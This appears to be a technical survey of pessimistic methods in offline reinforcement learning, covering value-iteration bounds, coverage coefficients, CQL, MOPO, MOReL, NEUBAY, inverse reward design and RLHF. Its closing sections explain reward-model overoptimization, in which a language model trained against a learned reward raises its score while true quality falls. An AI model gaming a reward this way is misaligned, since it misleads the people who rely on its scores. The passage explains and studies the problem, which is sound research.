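R(π*) − R(π̂) = [R(π*) − R̂(π*)] + [R̂(π*) − R̂(π̂)] + [R̂(π̂) − R(π̂)]

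The first bracket is the amount by which the agent underestimates the return of the best policy. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last is the amount by which the agent overestimates the return of the policy it chose, which the optimizer's curse inflates. If no estimate exceeds the true return, the last bracket cannot be positive either, so the loss is at most R(π*) − R̂(π*), however much the agent underestimates the other policies.

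An agent can get such estimates by subtracting a valid error margin b(π) from an ordinary estimate. Its loss is then at most 2b(π*), because the ordinary estimate for π* may be too low by up to b(π*), and the agent then subtracts another b(π*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove this bound in one line and regard it as folklore. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data contain little about the best policy but a lot about a fairly good one, the agent does nearly as well as that one.

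Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show how the guarantee changes when an agent subtracts only a fraction α of the margin. The loss is then at most

(1 + α) b(π*) + (1 − α) max over π of b(π)

At α = 0, the agent needs accurate estimates for every policy. They argue that this is a problem in practice because most tasks have far more policies than data and most policies are bad, so an overrated policy is probably a bad one. The bound is always lowest at α = 1, but they say the best α is generally between 0 and 1. This is probably because valid margins are usually larger than the actual errors.

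They also compare this approach with penalizing policies for departing from the recorded behavior. The second approach is simpler, since the agent doesn't have to estimate its uncertainty, but the agent may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. It also does worse if someone adds many random actions to a few expert records, because the agent then stays close to the mixture. An agent that penalizes uncertainty can still follow the expert.

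### Pessimistic value iteration

There are usually too many policies to score one by one. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, instead subtracts a penalty at each step of planning. Suppose each episode lasts H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, calculating for each state and action

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s, a, s′) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Γₕ(s, a)

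Here r̂ₕ and P̂ₕ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities at step h, and V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest value of Q̂ₕ₊₁(s′, a) over all actions a. The algorithm also keeps Q̂ₕ between zero and the maximum total reward possible over the remaining steps.

The penalty Γₕ has to be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next-state value, for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. If it is, the final step's values are not too high, so the previous step's values are not too high either, and so on back to the start. The loss is then at most

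2 Σ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the sum runs over steps and the expectation over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

In a small environment with deterministic transitions, the penalty for a state-action pair with N records is roughly proportional to 1/√N. Quadrupling the records of every pair on the optimal path would halve the bound, but more records of other pairs would not change it. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which path is optimal. It can also outperform the people who generated the data, because their frequent bad choices don't affect the bound.

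Jin and colleagues assume only that the recorded rewards and transitions came from the environment the agent will face. They make no assumption about how people chose the recorded actions. If the data contain little information about the optimal path, the guarantee still holds but is weak. It offers no protection if the environment changes afterwards.

They also apply the method to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The penalty is

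Γₕ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the feature vector of the state and action, and Λₕ adds up φφᵀ over the records for step h, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the data rarely contain. It has the same form as the bonus that optimistic online algorithms add to encourage exploration, with the sign reversed. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected loss is at least a constant times the summed square roots along the optimal path. The upper bound is larger by a factor of β, which is proportional to dH apart from logarithms.

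### How much the data must cover

To turn these bounds into numbers of records, researchers use coverage coefficients. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends on a state-action pair, and d_D(s, a) the share of the records for that pair. The coefficient is

C(π) = max over s and a of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Single-policy coverage requires only that C* = C(π*) is finite. If a tenth of the records come from the best policy, C* is at most 10, whatever the rest contain. All-policy coverage requires C(π) to be small for every policy, which may be impossible. A decision tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has about a million paths, so for any dataset, C(π) is at least about a million for some policy.

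A finite C(π) would not be enough for some older methods, such as importance sampling, which evaluates a policy by weighting each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under that policy than under the policy that collected the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the recorded actions were chosen at random. For a policy that always takes the same action, C(π) is only 2, but after 20 steps the weights can reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

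The best possible rate for small state spaces is now known up to logarithmic factors. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that finding a policy within ε of the best requires

SC* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, and that pessimistic value iteration needs no more. With a generative model, the rate had the number of actions A in place of C*. Data from the optimal policy itself, for which C* = 1, are therefore A times as efficient as sampling every pair equally often.

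C* can overstate how much data is needed when the data are evenly spread. If every pair has the same number of records and the best policy spends nearly all its time on one pair, C* is close to SA, and the formula gives a data requirement S times that for a generative model. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) corrects this with a clipped coefficient, which counts any share of the policy's time above 1/S as 1/S. The coefficient for evenly spread data is then at most A, and the two rates match.

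When episodes last H steps and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the corresponding rate is H³SC*/ε² episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this holds for every ε up to H, whereas many earlier results applied only to very large datasets. These results are for methods that estimate a model. Chen and colleagues note that standard versions of Q-learning need more data in some cases. It is an open question whether any method that avoids storing a model can always match the best rate.

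Long-run average reward requires a different kind of coverage. A policy may pass through some states only at the beginning. These states don't affect its average once it has left them, but the agent still has to learn how to leave them. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) therefore accounts for coverage of these transient states.

Rashidinejad and coauthors used a coverage coefficient, C*, to measure how close a dataset is to one produced by an expert. For a choice among actions in a single state, C* is one divided by the best action's share of the records. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) reports that Rashidinejad and coauthors found LCB optimal for a wide range of C*, but not when the best action has more than half of the records. In that case, copying the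 most common action works better. If the best action has a 60% chance of appearing in each record, it will have a majority in 100 records about 97% of the time, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of records.

### Pessimism with very many states

When there are so many states that most never recur, the agent cannot count visits to each one, so it needs a class F of candidate value functions that generalize across states. In 2021, Xie and coauthors proposed a method for this case called Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Jiang and Xie describe in their survey. For each policy, the agent keeps every function in F that nearly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

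If F contains a policy's true value function, that function will very probably pass the test, so the score will not exceed the true return. The loss compared with any policy π is then at most proportional to

√(C(π) log(|F||Π|/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of records, Π is the set of policies considered, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Without pessimism, the bound would contain the largest coefficient of any policy instead of C(π). If that coefficient is a million and the best policy's is 10, pessimism reduces the data required for a given bound by a factor of 100,000.

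Bellman-consistent pessimism lowers only the estimated return from the start, while pessimistic value iteration lowers the value of every state and action. The difference can be large. Suppose the agent's errors have the form a + bx, where x is a feature of the state. Suppose also that the data contain only states with x = 0, while a policy spends half its time at x = 1 and half at x = −1. The data provide no information about b, but b cancels out in the policy's average, so Bellman-consistent pessimism can still evaluate the policy accurately. Pessimistic value iteration would subtract a large penalty at both x = 1 and x = −1.

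Testing whether a function satisfies the Bellman equation is difficult because random transitions make its value in one state differ from the recorded reward plus its discounted value in the next, even if the function is correct. The size of this noise depends on the function, so the agent takes the function's prediction error and subtracts the smallest error that any function in F can achieve for the same targets. For this to work well, F must also contain the functions that result from applying the Bellman update to its members. Adding functions to F can break this condition, because their updates may lie outside F. Xie and coauthors' guarantee requires the condition only for the comparison policy, but F must contain the true value function of every policy considered. *A Tutorial* (2025) cites a proof that it is not enough in general for F to contain the value function of a single policy.

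Searching all policies is impractical, so Xie and coauthors also give an iterative version. The agent finds the lowest consistent value function f for its current policy, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηf(s, a)) with a small η, rescales the probabilities and repeats. To act, it picks one of the resulting policies at random at the start of each episode. The method is efficient when F is linear, but finding f is difficult with neural networks and requires other approximations.

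Recent work applies similar ideas to corrupted data and to data without rewards for individual steps. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) also penalizes a policy's overall value instead of each state-action pair. In linear problems where only a few features matter, its bound depends on the number of relevant features rather than the total. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers datasets that record only the outcome of each episode. If that outcome is a sum of rewards, regression can recover the reward for each step, and the amount of data needed depends on coverage of state-action pairs rather than whole episodes. Learning may be intractable if the outcome depends nonlinearly on the episode.

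### A penalty as a worst case

Subtracting a penalty Γ is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a suitable uncertainty set. For a given estimate of the next state's value, let the set for each state-action pair contain every next-state distribution whose expected value is at least the nominal expectation minus Γ. If some distribution gives a value that low, the minimum over the set equals this bound, and robust value iteration makes the same update as pessimistic value iteration.

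The chi-squared ball described earlier leads to a similar penalty. If a pair has N records and the ball has a small radius c/N, the ball lowers the expectation by √c times the standard error of the estimated mean. A pair with no records needs a set that contains every distribution. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) solves the offline problem with uncertainty sets instead of penalties.

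An agent can also use one set for the whole model. Jiang and Xie describe a version in which the agent keeps every model that assigns the recorded transitions nearly as high a likelihood as the best-fitting model, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models. Uehara and Sun studied this kind of pessimism in 2021. The guarantee resembles the one for Bellman-consistent pessimism, but it has no |Π| term because the set of models does not depend on the policy. Like the single error budget described earlier, this set rules out models that are badly wrong in many places at once. However, it is not rectangular, so the worst model is generally hard to find.

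In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) ask how cautious such an estimate has to be when the goal is long-run average reward and the data are a single recorded sequence of T steps. An estimate disappoints if the policy's true average reward is lower than the estimate. They take all models within relative entropy ρ of the observed transition frequencies and use the worst-case average reward over this set as the estimate. The chance of disappointment then falls roughly as exp(−ρT), which is about 0.7% for ρ = 0.01 and T = 500. Among estimates whose chance of disappointment falls this fast, none is less conservative as T grows. This set is not rectangular either, but their approximate algorithm did well on standard test problems.

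### Whether pessimism is optimal

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case. Xiao and colleagues show that this depends on how one defines the worst case. They study a single choice among k actions, where action i has nᵢ records and each rule picks the action with the highest

average recorded reward + α/√nᵢ

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule like LCB, a positive α gives an optimistic one like UCB, and α = 0 gives a neutral one. If α is not too far from zero, all these rules have a worst-case loss of about 1/√n_min for fixed numbers of records, where n_min is the smallest nᵢ. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

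LCB does badly when the action with the fewest records is the best, and UCB does badly when that action is slightly worse than the others. Comparing the two rules only on their worst problems therefore does not distinguish them. In the example with 10,000 records of the good action, n_min is 1, so the bound does not rule out the maximum loss for any rule, even though LCB almost always chooses correctly.

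Comparing rules problem by problem does not identify a best rule either. With two actions, a rule biased towards either one does very well when that action is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that no single rule can stay within a constant factor of both biased rules as data accumulate. This result has limited practical importance because the losses in their proof are already exponentially small.

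Pessimism does outperform the other rules under a weighted criterion. This criterion divides a rule's loss by the expected error of a statistician who is told which action is best and estimates its average reward, so a large loss counts for less when the best action has few records. LCB's worst ratio is at most proportional to √(log n), where n is the total number of records. For UCB and the neutral rule, the ratio can exceed this bound by any factor.

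This criterion favors pessimism almost by design, since LCB's loss is at most twice the error margin for the best action. Sentenac and colleagues explain that the results of Rashidinejad and coauthors do not contradict those of Xiao and colleagues, because Rashidinejad and coauthors fix C* before looking for the worst problem. Fixing C* first excludes datasets with hardly any records of the best action, where LCB performs worst.

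The reason to prefer pessimism is therefore a belief that the data probably contain plenty of records of at least one good policy. That is plausible for records of competent doctors or drivers, and it can be true even if nobody chose the actions well. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of actions has unlimited records and the rest have one each. With 10 actions and 5 in the subset, LCB has a better upper bound than UCB with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, the guaranteed probability is only one half. In simulations, LCB's actual performance followed the same pattern. UCB performed best when the data contained many records of bad actions and few of good ones.

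An agent with a reliable prior has less need for a penalty because averaging over the posterior removes the bias towards overestimated policies. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) confirmed in simulations that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean did better than a pessimistic choice on average over problems drawn from the prior. In the example of 100 actions with one record each, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 shrinks a record of 2.5 to an estimate of 0.5, well below the good action's estimate of about 1. If the prior were too wide, the agent would shrink the records too little and might still choose a worthless action.

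### When the agent can keep learning

Many agents start with a dataset and keep learning in use. Sentenac and colleagues compare LCB and UCB in this setting, again for repeated choices among actions in one state. Suppose one action has 9,900 records and another has 100. For a single decision, both rules have a worst-case expected loss of about 0.1 compared with the best action, ignoring constants and logarithms. LCB loses at most about 0.01 compared with the policy that generated the data, while UCB can lose about 0.1. A hospital that wants to do no worse than its current practice therefore has good reason to choose LCB.

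Over a million decisions, UCB loses at most about 1,400 in total compared with always taking the best action, while LCB can lose 100,000. LCB may reject the better action at the start and never collect the data that would change its estimate, like the worst-case agent that always took the safe payment.

Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that switches between UCB and LCB. It keeps a budget based on how much its guaranteed reward to date exceeds a cautious benchmark. It follows UCB when the budget can cover the reward it might lose by exploring, and LCB otherwise. For many datasets, its guarantees are close to those of the better rule at every horizon, both against the best action and against the policy that generated the data. A designer still has to choose how much short-term loss to allow, and the proofs so far cover only problems with a single state.

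## Pessimistic and Bayesian methods for offline learning with neural networks

A neural network assigns a value to every action, including actions that never appear in the data. An agent in a large problem cannot set its error margin by counting records, so it needs another way to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions.

Errors also spread during training, because Q-learning computes an action's value partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. If the network overrates an unrecorded action there, the error passes back to earlier states.

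Four methods from 2020 to 2022 implement pessimism in different ways. They no longer have the highest scores, but newer methods still build on them.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds one term to the error that the network minimizes:

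α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions)

Both averages run over the recorded states. The term lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary training error keeps the values of recorded actions close to what the data support. With a suitable α, the term therefore mostly lowers the values of unrecorded actions.

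If the agent uses a table instead of a network, each update subtracts

α (π(s, a)/β(s, a) − 1)

from the value of action a in state s, where β(s, a) is the share of the records for s in which someone took a. Suppose 90% of the records show action A and 10% show B, while the policy picks each half the time. The update lowers B's value by 4α and raises A's by 0.44α. On average over the policy's choices, the value falls by 1.78α. This average is α times the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data, so it is never negative. If α is large enough to cover sampling error, the estimated value of the policy in each recorded state is at most its true value, although the estimates for single actions may be too high.

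CQL treats an action as doubtful if the policy takes it more often than it appears in the data, and makes no separate estimate of uncertainty. Ten records and ten million records in the same proportions therefore lead to the same reduction in estimated value, so a designer has to lower α as data accumulate. The basic proof also assumes that the data for each state contain every action the policy might take there, which is rarely true in large problems. In experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

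### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on simulated experience, called rollouts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble of networks as the model and replace each predicted reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error. The policy may leave the recorded data when the predicted gain is worth the penalty.

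If the penalty is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return. Without the penalty, the two returns differ by γ times a discounted sum of one-step errors, each of which is the model's error in the expected value of the next state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values are at most 1/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so each one-step error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. The guarantee therefore holds if u is never below that distance and λ is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and an L1 error of only 0.02 leads to a penalty of at least 1.98, almost twice the largest possible reward.

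Yu and colleagues assume such a u in the proof but use a rough substitute in practice. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) confirms that the substitute is the largest of these standard deviations. Later accounts, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between the networks, which is a different quantity. A predicted standard deviation mainly measures randomness in the environment. The penalty can therefore be large for a random outcome that the data covers well, such as a coin toss, and small for an unfamiliar transition if every network is confident, even if their predictions differ.

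*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that penalties based on the spread of the whole ensemble's predictions tracked the model's errors best. The best penalty weight and rollout length varied greatly between tasks. MOPO can be too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose records are in the dataset.

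### Ending rollouts and training an adversary

*MOReL* (2020) sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a simulated policy reaches an unknown pair, it receives a large negative reward and moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave. In practice, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a threshold. The method relies on this test to catch every pair where the model is badly wrong, but the test misses pairs where all the networks make the same mistake.

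Suppose a familiar route earns 5, and a shortcut through two uncertain steps earns 10. If MOPO's penalty is 2 per uncertain step, the shortcut is worth 6 and the agent takes it. MOReL ends the rollout at the first uncertain step with a large negative reward, so its agent takes the familiar route. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts at uncertain steps, but without the large negative reward. Ending a rollout with zero reward discourages the agent only if it could expect a positive return from continuing.

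*RAMBO-RL* (2022) instead trains the model adversarially, alternating between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to lower the policy's value, while keeping the model close to the recorded transitions. This approximates a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains every model with a small enough average error on the data. RAMBO needs no separate uncertainty estimate, but its guarantee requires the real environment to be in the set. The error limit applies only to recorded state-action pairs, so the predictions the model can make elsewhere depend on how the network generalizes. Because training changes the model in small steps, it may also fail to find the worst model in the set.

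### The strongest pessimistic methods

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with their successors on D4RL and NeoRL, two widely used collections of offline datasets. A random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, though a good agent can score higher. On D4RL's 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, CQL averages 61.6, RAMBO 68.9 and MOPO 70.3. The highest average is 83.6, from VIPO, a 2025 method that trains its model to match the data on values as well as transitions.

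Pessimistic methods can also use very long rollouts. ADM-v2, published in 2026, simulates complete episodes of up to 1,000 steps and achieves strong results with an uncertainty penalty.

### Limited data as a hidden state

All these agents follow a fixed policy, whatever happens when they act. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that this wastes information. A dataset usually fits many MDPs, which differ where data are sparse. Even if the agent sees the whole state, it doesn't know which MDP it is in, so it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) had called this an epistemic POMDP in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. It has the same structure as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with the posterior given the offline data as its starting belief.

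In one example from the 2022 paper, an agent must leave a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. An image indicates which one, but the agent may misread it. If the agent is 70% sure of one door and 10% sure of each of the others, a fixed policy that always tries the most likely door escapes 70% of the time and otherwise keeps pushing at a locked door. An adaptive agent tries a different door after each failure and escapes within four attempts. Making the fixed policy more pessimistic does not help, because it still would not respond to failed attempts.

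A full posterior over models is impractical for large problems, so Ghosh and colleagues use an ensemble of value functions. All members start with equal weight. After each transition, the agent multiplies each member's weight by exp(−e²), where e is the difference between the member's prediction and the sum of the reward and the member's discounted estimate for the next state. If two members have errors of 0 and 1, their weights become 73% and 27%. The policy takes these weights as input and learns during training how to act for any combination of them.

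Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on mazes the agent had never seen. After training on 1,000 mazes, their agent solved 79% of the new ones, compared with 75% for a pessimistic agent, a difference within the reported margin of error. With 200 training mazes the gap was wider, at 31% against 23%. On D4RL the gains were small, which they attribute to data that seldom support several distinct hypotheses. Their method still used pessimism to train each value function, so these experiments do not show how a purely Bayesian agent performs.

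### One familiar arm and one unseen arm

Ni and colleagues removed the pessimism. Their simplest test is a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The dataset has 1,000 records of one arm, whose average reward is 0.5, and none of the other. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions differed from each other about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the recorded one.

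The penalized agent subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from each arm's predicted reward. If the multiple is large enough, the agent always picks the familiar arm and earns 0.5 per round on average, regardless of the other arm's reward. The Bayesian agent has no penalty. It has a memory and trains on simulated 100-round games that follow the networks' predictions, so it learns to try the unseen arm and then settle on whichever arm seems better.

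In the tests, the unseen arm had an average reward of 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the penalized one when the unseen arm was worse than the familiar arm, because it briefly tried the unseen arm. When the unseen arm was better, the Bayesian agent found it and earned clearly more. Trying an arm with an average reward of 0.01 five times reduces the expected total of 50 by about 2.5, while an arm with an average reward of 0.99 can increase it by as much as 49.

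This result depends on the prior. The data contain nothing about the unseen arm, so the range of predictions for it comes from the networks' random starting parameters and how the networks generalize. If every network had predicted less than 0.5, the agent would have had no reason to try the arm. Ghosh and colleagues expected adaptation not to help when the data contain no records of an alternative.

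Ni and colleagues also prove that in some problems the Bayesian policy does better than the robust one by a definite margin, with positive probability. They prove this by constructing a bandit, so the result does not establish how common such problems are.

### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", extends this approach to robot control. It first trains 128 networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the 100 that do best on held-out data. To create a rollout, it picks a recorded history and one network, then uses that network to simulate every step that follows. Many earlier methods switch networks at random between steps, which would make past transitions much less useful for working out which model is true. The policy has a memory and learns from both recorded and simulated steps.

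A rollout continues until the episode ends or the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded state-action pair. Unlike in MOReL, stopping brings no penalty. The agent adds its own estimate Q of the value still to come, so the total for a rollout of H steps is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

The estimate Q is the part most likely to be too high, because it may be for actions that don't appear in the data. Long rollouts reduce its influence. At γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks an error in Q to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

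The model's errors can also grow over long rollouts. NEUBAY limits this growth with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network and so caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. In one test without layer normalization, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

Rollouts typically lasted 64 to 512 steps, compared with 1 to 5 for MOPO. When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule stricter, ending rollouts at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded pairs exceeded, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent badly overestimated its values. Shrinking the ensemble to five networks lowered the average less, to 65.9.

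### Results on 33 datasets

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The last two rows cover only model-based methods. NEUBAY has a lower average score than the best pessimistic method on every benchmark, but it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets. Three of these gains were statistically significant. On a task where a robot hand handles a pen, the score rose from 74.1 to 91.3.

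Its success depends on the data. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by how well the recorded policies performed and how varied their behavior was.

| Recorded behavior | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11 | 5 |
| Fair, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Fair, narrow | 15 | 3 |

The bandit helps explain the first row, because an agent with poor records has more to gain from trying something else. Narrow data are harder, perhaps because the ensemble approximates a posterior poorly there. On one narrow dataset for a hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised this to 105.8. But even a very small penalty cut the average on four maze datasets from 43.2 to 5.0. On the walking and running tasks in D4RL, small penalties barely changed the average, and the largest reduced it to 57.4.

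It is less clear how much NEUBAY's success depends on adaptation. Removing the agent's memory, which it needs to adapt, lowered its score from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes, but only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's walking and running tasks. On NeoRL, the score rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. Much of the success on those last two benchmarks therefore seems to come from long rollouts.

Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real task environment, and reported the best results. This is common practice, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but a designer with only a fixed dataset could not run such tests.

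### Average return and irreversible mistakes

These scores are averages, so they do not show how often an agent fell or how bad its worst episode was. NEUBAY's record score of 106.4 on one walking dataset has a standard deviation of 23 across training runs, while the previous best method scored 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who can train and deploy only one agent might reasonably prefer the older method. The pessimistic methods' scores are also averages, so they are not evidence that those agents are safer.

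Averaging can also favor a gamble that most people would refuse. Suppose the unseen arm has a 60% chance of paying 0.99 per round and a 40% chance of destroying the machine on first use, after which nothing pays. Over 100 rounds, the familiar arm earns 50 on average and the unseen arm earns 0.6 × 99 = 59.4. An agent that maximizes average return therefore accepts a 40% risk of destroying the machine. That agent's calculation includes the risk, but an ensemble trained on records without any accidents may give accidents almost no weight.

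Exploring while acting is reasonable only if the agent can survive its mistakes and still has time to use what it learns. Choosing a wrong door or a poor bandit arm wastes a little time, and a simulated robot that falls starts again in the next episode, but a patient who receives a toxic dose may not recover.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for adaptive agents more broadly. A strongly pessimistic policy gives almost no probability to actions missing from the data, so later training may never discover that some of them are good. They accept that pessimism suits high-stakes uses, and argue that an adaptive agent can still be risk-averse. Because current benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves through experience, they propose scoring its total return over several episodes. This would reward learning,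 but gains in later episodes could still outweigh a disaster in the first.

For safety-critical uses, the NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty. In the bandit, a large enough penalty keeps the agent on the familiar arm. The robot experiments measured the penalty's effect on average return, but not whether it prevented dangerous actions.

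## Pessimism about a learned reward

In the problems so far, the agent mostly knew its reward function or observed the rewards directly. But a designer can specify the wrong reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer chooses rewards for these terrains and forgets about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

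### The stated reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βG)

where G is the true return, in the training environment, of an agent that follows the stated reward. A higher β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. The training environment has no lava, so reward functions that differ only in the value of lava fit the stated reward equally well. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the stated reward.

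Computing this posterior exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an approximation that takes less computation. The robot works out how the stated reward would make it behave in training, then infers the true reward as if it had watched an expert behave that way β times.

Averaging over the posterior would not protect the robot. Returns are linear in rewards, so maximizing the average return is the same as planning with the average reward. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, its average value is 0, and the robot drives through it. The robot in the experiments instead drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Choosing the worst function separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole route. The stepwise choice is more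 cautious, much like a rectangular uncertainty set, and it doesn't require the sample to contain a single function that is pessimistic about every terrain.

The robot reliably avoided lava in simple grids where it could recognize lava as a separate terrain. It also did well when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and the designer fitted a reward directly to them. It did worse when the designer's reward used the output of a classifier that was trained on the three familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target.

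This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. A worst-case choice also depends on the reference point for rewards. Suppose action A earns 10 under one possible reward function and 4 under another, while action B earns 2 and 5. The robot picks A because its worst case is better. But if the robot measures rewards relative to B, A scores 8 and −1 while B scores 0 under both, so the robot picks B. An agent that maximized the average would choose A either way.

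### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models often train a reward model instead of writing a reward by hand. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

so a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest form it is a one-step decision problem, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

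The reward model is most reliable on responses similar to the ones that people compared. Training moves the language model away from such responses and towards ones that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. If training continues, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

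*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured overoptimization using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies optimized against them. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first grows with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the original model, then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

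### When the most likely reward misleads

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that more comparisons may not fix the errors of an agent that maximizes a learned reward. The paper assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features. In one problem with four actions, an agent that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1, while a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

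A response that people seldom compare can look best by luck, just as a rarely recorded action can. Suppose people compare response C with the best response only once, and C's true reward is lower by 1. C has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, its most likely reward is as high as the reward model allows, so the agent chooses C.

The pessimistic agent scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over all the reward functions in a confidence set:

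estimated reward − c √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

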